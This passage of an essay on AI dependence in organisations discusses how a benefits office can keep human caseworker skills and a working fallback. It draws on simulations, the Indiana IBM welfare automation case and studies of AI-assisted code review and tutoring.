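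Outside help is not always quick either. The state agencies can pass claims to federal staff, who handled a record 4.8% of them in 2025. But some state directors told the Board that the federal staff needed a lot of training and supervision from state employees.

The experts' skills may also fade while they wait for newcomers to become useful. Gan and Gan give an example in which people lose a tenth of their ability each period and new training starts to help only after four periods. An organisation that begins with exactly the ability it needs will have only about 73% of it left in the last period before the training helps. To have enough throughout, it has to begin with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times as much. As they put it, "a promise to retrain is not a reserve". The office could manage with less if working by hand during the outage kept its experts in practice.

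### A rehearsal and a stopping rule

An office can have enough experts on paper but nobody who can log in to the old database. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a framework for managing firms' dependence on AI, counts a documented fallback as a safeguard only if staff remain competent to use it and practise doing so. It calls a fallback "fictional" if the manual process has disappeared, regardless of what the firm's register of dependencies records.

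The director could begin with a mild rehearsal in which one team spends a week deciding new claims without seeing the system's answers. The system would still decide the same claims, so claimants would get their letters on time. The rehearsal would reveal missing forms and forgotten rules, but not whether the team could cope with a growing queue, so the office would eventually need to switch the system off for a few days as well.

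It could also rehearse working more cautiously, since people can catch more errors during an outage by objecting to more decisions. In Gan and Gan's model, when the AI fails, the organisation with the least human skill catches 21.5% of errors if it tolerates false alarms in 5% of correct cases, and 50.6% if it tolerates them in 20%. For the benefits office, this would mean holding back more refusals for a second look, which would delay many that were correct.

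*Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) recommends that organisations identify before deployment which events will trigger a review and who can change how the system operates. The director might write down that the office will not hand over any more types of claim if caseworkers catch fewer than 70 of 100 known errors, or if fewer than 34 experts remain. The office needs 100 caseworkers, and 34 is the smallest number of experts who could restore that total in one round of training.

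The office should write the rule down early, because a director with a disappointing result has every reason to decide that the test was too hard. Someone who has not promised the ministry same-day decisions should also have the power to enforce the rule. The rule can be fairly strict, since stopping further delegation is much easier than reversing past delegation.

### What it costs to keep a way back

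There are several ways to stop the number of experts from falling that low, but most of the evidence for them comes from other kinds of work.

The most direct way to preserve a skill is to make people keep working without AI. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep their licences active. An operator who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before returning, and all operators take an operating test each year. Tsim and colleagues consider deskilling the easiest failure to treat in principle, because an employer can bring back the practice that AI displaced. Bringing it back does not help newcomers who never had the skill.

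Pilots who have flown by hand recently tend to fly better, but Gan and Gan cite no study that isolates how a change in practice affects people's later ability to catch errors. Simulations don't help much in deciding how much practice people need. Park and colleagues conclude from a computer model that requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI would preserve most human capability, but with a very capable AI, the simulated people still lost more than half of their skill under that rule. Employers also have to record the practice. In 2016, government auditors found that the US Federal Aviation Administration, which had encouraged manual flying, was not in a good position to know how often pilots did it.

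When staff spend hours practising, their office decides fewer claims than it would have with the AI in that time. Turner (2026), in *AI doesn't need to replace humans to weaken human capability*, reports a less time-consuming proposal, in which people think about a problem before they prompt an AI and make the final decision themselves. The advice is sensible, but Turner presents no test of it.

Training people before they get AI should help them recognise its mistakes, as it does for the bookkeeper who learned arithmetic before she used a calculator. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews the main trials of AI and learning. These trials randomly varied whether people had AI or what kind of help it gave, not whether they learned the work first, so they provide little direct evidence about whether learning first helps. In the larger office, each trainee would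 cost six months' salary, and an expert would decide 150 fewer claims. An office could recover some of this by giving trainees easy claims that the AI could handle. Tomašev and colleagues similarly propose that systems for delegating tasks should include people's development as an objective.

AI tutors that withhold answers have been tested in the most experiments. Bastani and colleagues' hint-giving tutor avoided most or all of the harm that an ordinary chatbot did to students' exam results. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that this does not show that students learned more with the tutor than they would have without AI.

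Other trials are more encouraging. Fan describes one by Kumar and colleagues, in which 968 people practised communicating with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them, and improved by almost one standard deviation. In another, by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked it for explanations. Withholding direct feedback can also go too far. Alsaiari and colleagues found that students who received it had about three times the odds of revising their work as students who received only prompts to reflect, and that a mixture of the two worked best.

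An AI tutor may also replace some of an expert's teaching time, which would make a large difference to an office with five experts. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools, in which those with an AI tutor did at least as well as those with human tutors. But experts checked every message before the pupils saw it, approving 76.4% with almost no changes and rewriting the rest. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, a test for admission to graduate study. Neither trial involved learning to judge cases like benefit claims, where a tutor that misread a rule would pass the mistake on to trainees.

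Building such a tutor also takes more than telling a chatbot not to give answers, according to *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026). The paper leaves for future work a controlled test of withholding and the question of how much friction students will tolerate before they give up on the tool. Caseworkers who have an ordinary chatbot on their phones might not tolerate much friction.

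Adopting AI in stages lets an organisation compare places that have it with places that don't. In 2006 Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to automate applications for food assistance, cash benefits and Medicaid, which is public health insurance for people on low incomes. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, the system began reaching counties in late 2007 and had reached 59 of 92 when the state ended it two years later. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) uses this gradual rollout to measure the harm the system did.

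However, Indiana introduced only the technology in stages. It had already moved about 1,500 state caseworkers to IBM's team in March 2007, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Official admits welfare privatization lacks personal touch*. An office that wants to be able to reverse the change has to move its staff in stages too. The drawback is that claimants in the last counties would wait longest for a system that turned out to be good.

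If an expert costs £40,000 a year, keeping 40 in reserve instead of five costs the larger office an extra £1.4 million a year. In the calculation above, the extra experts make the backlog 112,500 claims smaller if the system disappears. If the chance of that is 5% a year, they keep an average of 5,625 claims a year out of the backlog, at about £250 per claim. The real cost is lower because the experts can spend the rest of their time hearing appeals and checking the system. No study shows how large a reserve an office like this needs, so the director has to work from her own tests.

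A second supplier protects an office from an outage or a sudden price rise. *The AI Resilience Gap* recommends building software so that one provider's model can replace another's, and the exit plans that European banks must keep serve a similar purpose. The office would pay for a second contract and for regular tests that the replacement works. But it would have no more people who could judge a claim, and the two systems might make the same mistakes. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models from different companies, asked for a metaphor for time, all gave one of two answers. Producing a metaphor is very different from applying housing law, so the office would have to compare the two systems on its own claims.

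### A way back that nobody would use

An office could pay for all of this and still never go back to deciding claims without AI. Suppose the larger office keeps all 100 caseworkers, and they remain just as skilled. Because the AI decides claims in minutes, the ministry asks for more frequent checks on claimants' incomes, and the office soon makes 30,000 decisions a month. Without the AI, its caseworkers could make only a third of them. If AI keeps getting faster and cheaper, this gap will widen every year, and the office may be paying for a fallback that no director would choose to use.

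Software companies already provide some evidence of this. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The average developer went from 21.2 proposed code changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise had other causes, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied each developer's output by 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose how much to use AI. On that estimate, a developer who gave up AI would lose nearly a third of their output even if they could program as well as ever.

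Reviewing the changes became harder too. The company produced 3.1 times as many changes as before, but had only 1.5 times as many human reviewers. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%, so to return to the old rate they would have to comment on almost twice as many changes as they do now.

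The company may have no reason to go back. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that this measure misses many defects and does not measure how easy the code will be to maintain.

AI review alone does not seem to solve the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, in which those who reviewed code with AI found it no easier to keep up. That may be partly because people who were struggling turned to AI. Developers found it more useful to have time and support for reviewing, catch problems earlier, and save human attention for what mattered most.

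The objection is right about returning to full human work. If the larger office would need 300 caseworkers to do that, the director should stop describing the AI system as easy to reverse, however skilled her staff are. But reversibility depends partly on cost, so this already counts against the system under the test, provided she repeats the test as the workload grows.

A smaller group of experts can still be useful to an office that will never again decide all its claims by hand. They can decide urgent claims during an outage, judge whether a competitor's system is better, and measure how often the present one is wrong. The work of measuring errors hardly grows with the number of claims. A random sample of 400 decisions would estimate an error rate of 5% to within about two percentage points, whether the office made 10,000 decisions a month or 30,000. Correcting the errors would take longer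 in the busier office because it would have more of them.

If the office's only system disappeared for a year, the experts could not keep up its work. The office would need another supplier, or the ministry would have to go back to checking incomes less often. The director could therefore ask the ministry to agree, before adding any work, on which checks to drop in an emergency.

### Two cases where other tests disagree

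Some people would judge a delegation by standards other than reversibility. One is *net benefit*, or whether the delegation does more good than harm. Another is *resilience*, the ability to keep working through a disruption and recover from it. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* warns that firms can lose resilience while maintaining their output. A third is *accountability*, which requires that somebody can explain a decision and answer for it. Others care about the *worth of the skill itself*, as Ferdman does for a few core human capacities.

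Indiana's contract with IBM would have done fairly well on the reversibility test. The state could cancel it, a third of the counties had never switched, and people who knew the old system were still around. The state did cancel it and planned a "hybrid system" that kept successful parts of the old face-to-face service, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indiana cancels $1.3B welfare contract*.

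By then the system had done a lot of harm. A year after it arrived, enrolment had fallen by 15% for food assistance, 24% for cash benefits and 4% for Medicaid, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. IEEE Spectrum's *Indiana Threatens to End $1.2 Billion Welfare Contract* reports that the share of claims the system mishandled had risen from 4.38% to 18.2%. Although people who dropped out were less needy on average than those who stayed, among people already receiving benefits the needier ones tended to lose them. Unless the savings were enormous, the contract fails on net benefit.

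The Indiana case also does poorly on accountability. The state and IBM sued each other in 2010, and the litigation ended only in 2019, when Indiana's Supreme Court upheld an award of $128 million to the state, less nearly $50 million that the state owed IBM in fees (Insurance Journal, 2019). The case does better on resilience, since the state kept its benefit programmes running and replaced the system. A state official blamed many of the errors on the loss of face-to-face contact. Anyone who values that contact for its own sake would have objected even if errors had not increased.

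The reversibility test would have given officials a better warning if they had asked whether the consequences could be reversed, as well as the contract. The state got its function back, but Wu and Meyer found that much of the fall in Medicaid enrolment persisted after the system had gone.

The tests disagree in the opposite direction about a very good AI tool. Gan and Gan simulate organisations that use AI tools of different quality to help people catch errors. The best tool catches so many errors that its organisation stops giving people any practice. Over a long period that includes breakdowns, this organisation misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weakest tool misses 15.0%. But on the day the tool fails after long use, people in the organisation with the best tool catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% in the one with the weakest. Nobody has measured these rates in a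 real office.

The better tool is clearly preferable on net benefit but strongly disfavoured on reversibility. Its result on resilience is between the two, because people in the simulation relearn quickly and nearly close the gap within ten periods. Whether that is soon enough depends on the consequences of the errors in the meantime.

Holding organisations accountable for their mistakes improves the fallback when a tool fails but doesn't guarantee an adequate one. In the main simulation, the organisation bears all the harm from the errors it misses and still decides that practice isn't worthwhile. With a tool of middling quality, an organisation that bears all the harm catches 50% of errors when the tool fails, compared with 23% for one that bears only 30% of the harm.

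Somebody who values the skill itself would regret losing it even if the tool never failed. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests, however, that people who lose technical skills might develop humanistic ones in their place, such as judgement and self-reflection. That would be little comfort to staff in the benefits office, where judgement is the skill people are losing.

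Money can partly resolve the conflict between net benefit and reversibility. Gan and Gan also calculate what happens if each organisation must always keep enough skill to catch half of the errors without its tool. For the organisation with the best tool, this requirement raises costs, including the harm from missed errors, by about 15%, from 0.70 to 0.81 per period. That is still less than half of the 1.84 for the organisation with the weakest tool. People at the organisation with the best tool would be less prepared for a breakdown than people at the one with the weakest, but much better prepared than without the requirement.
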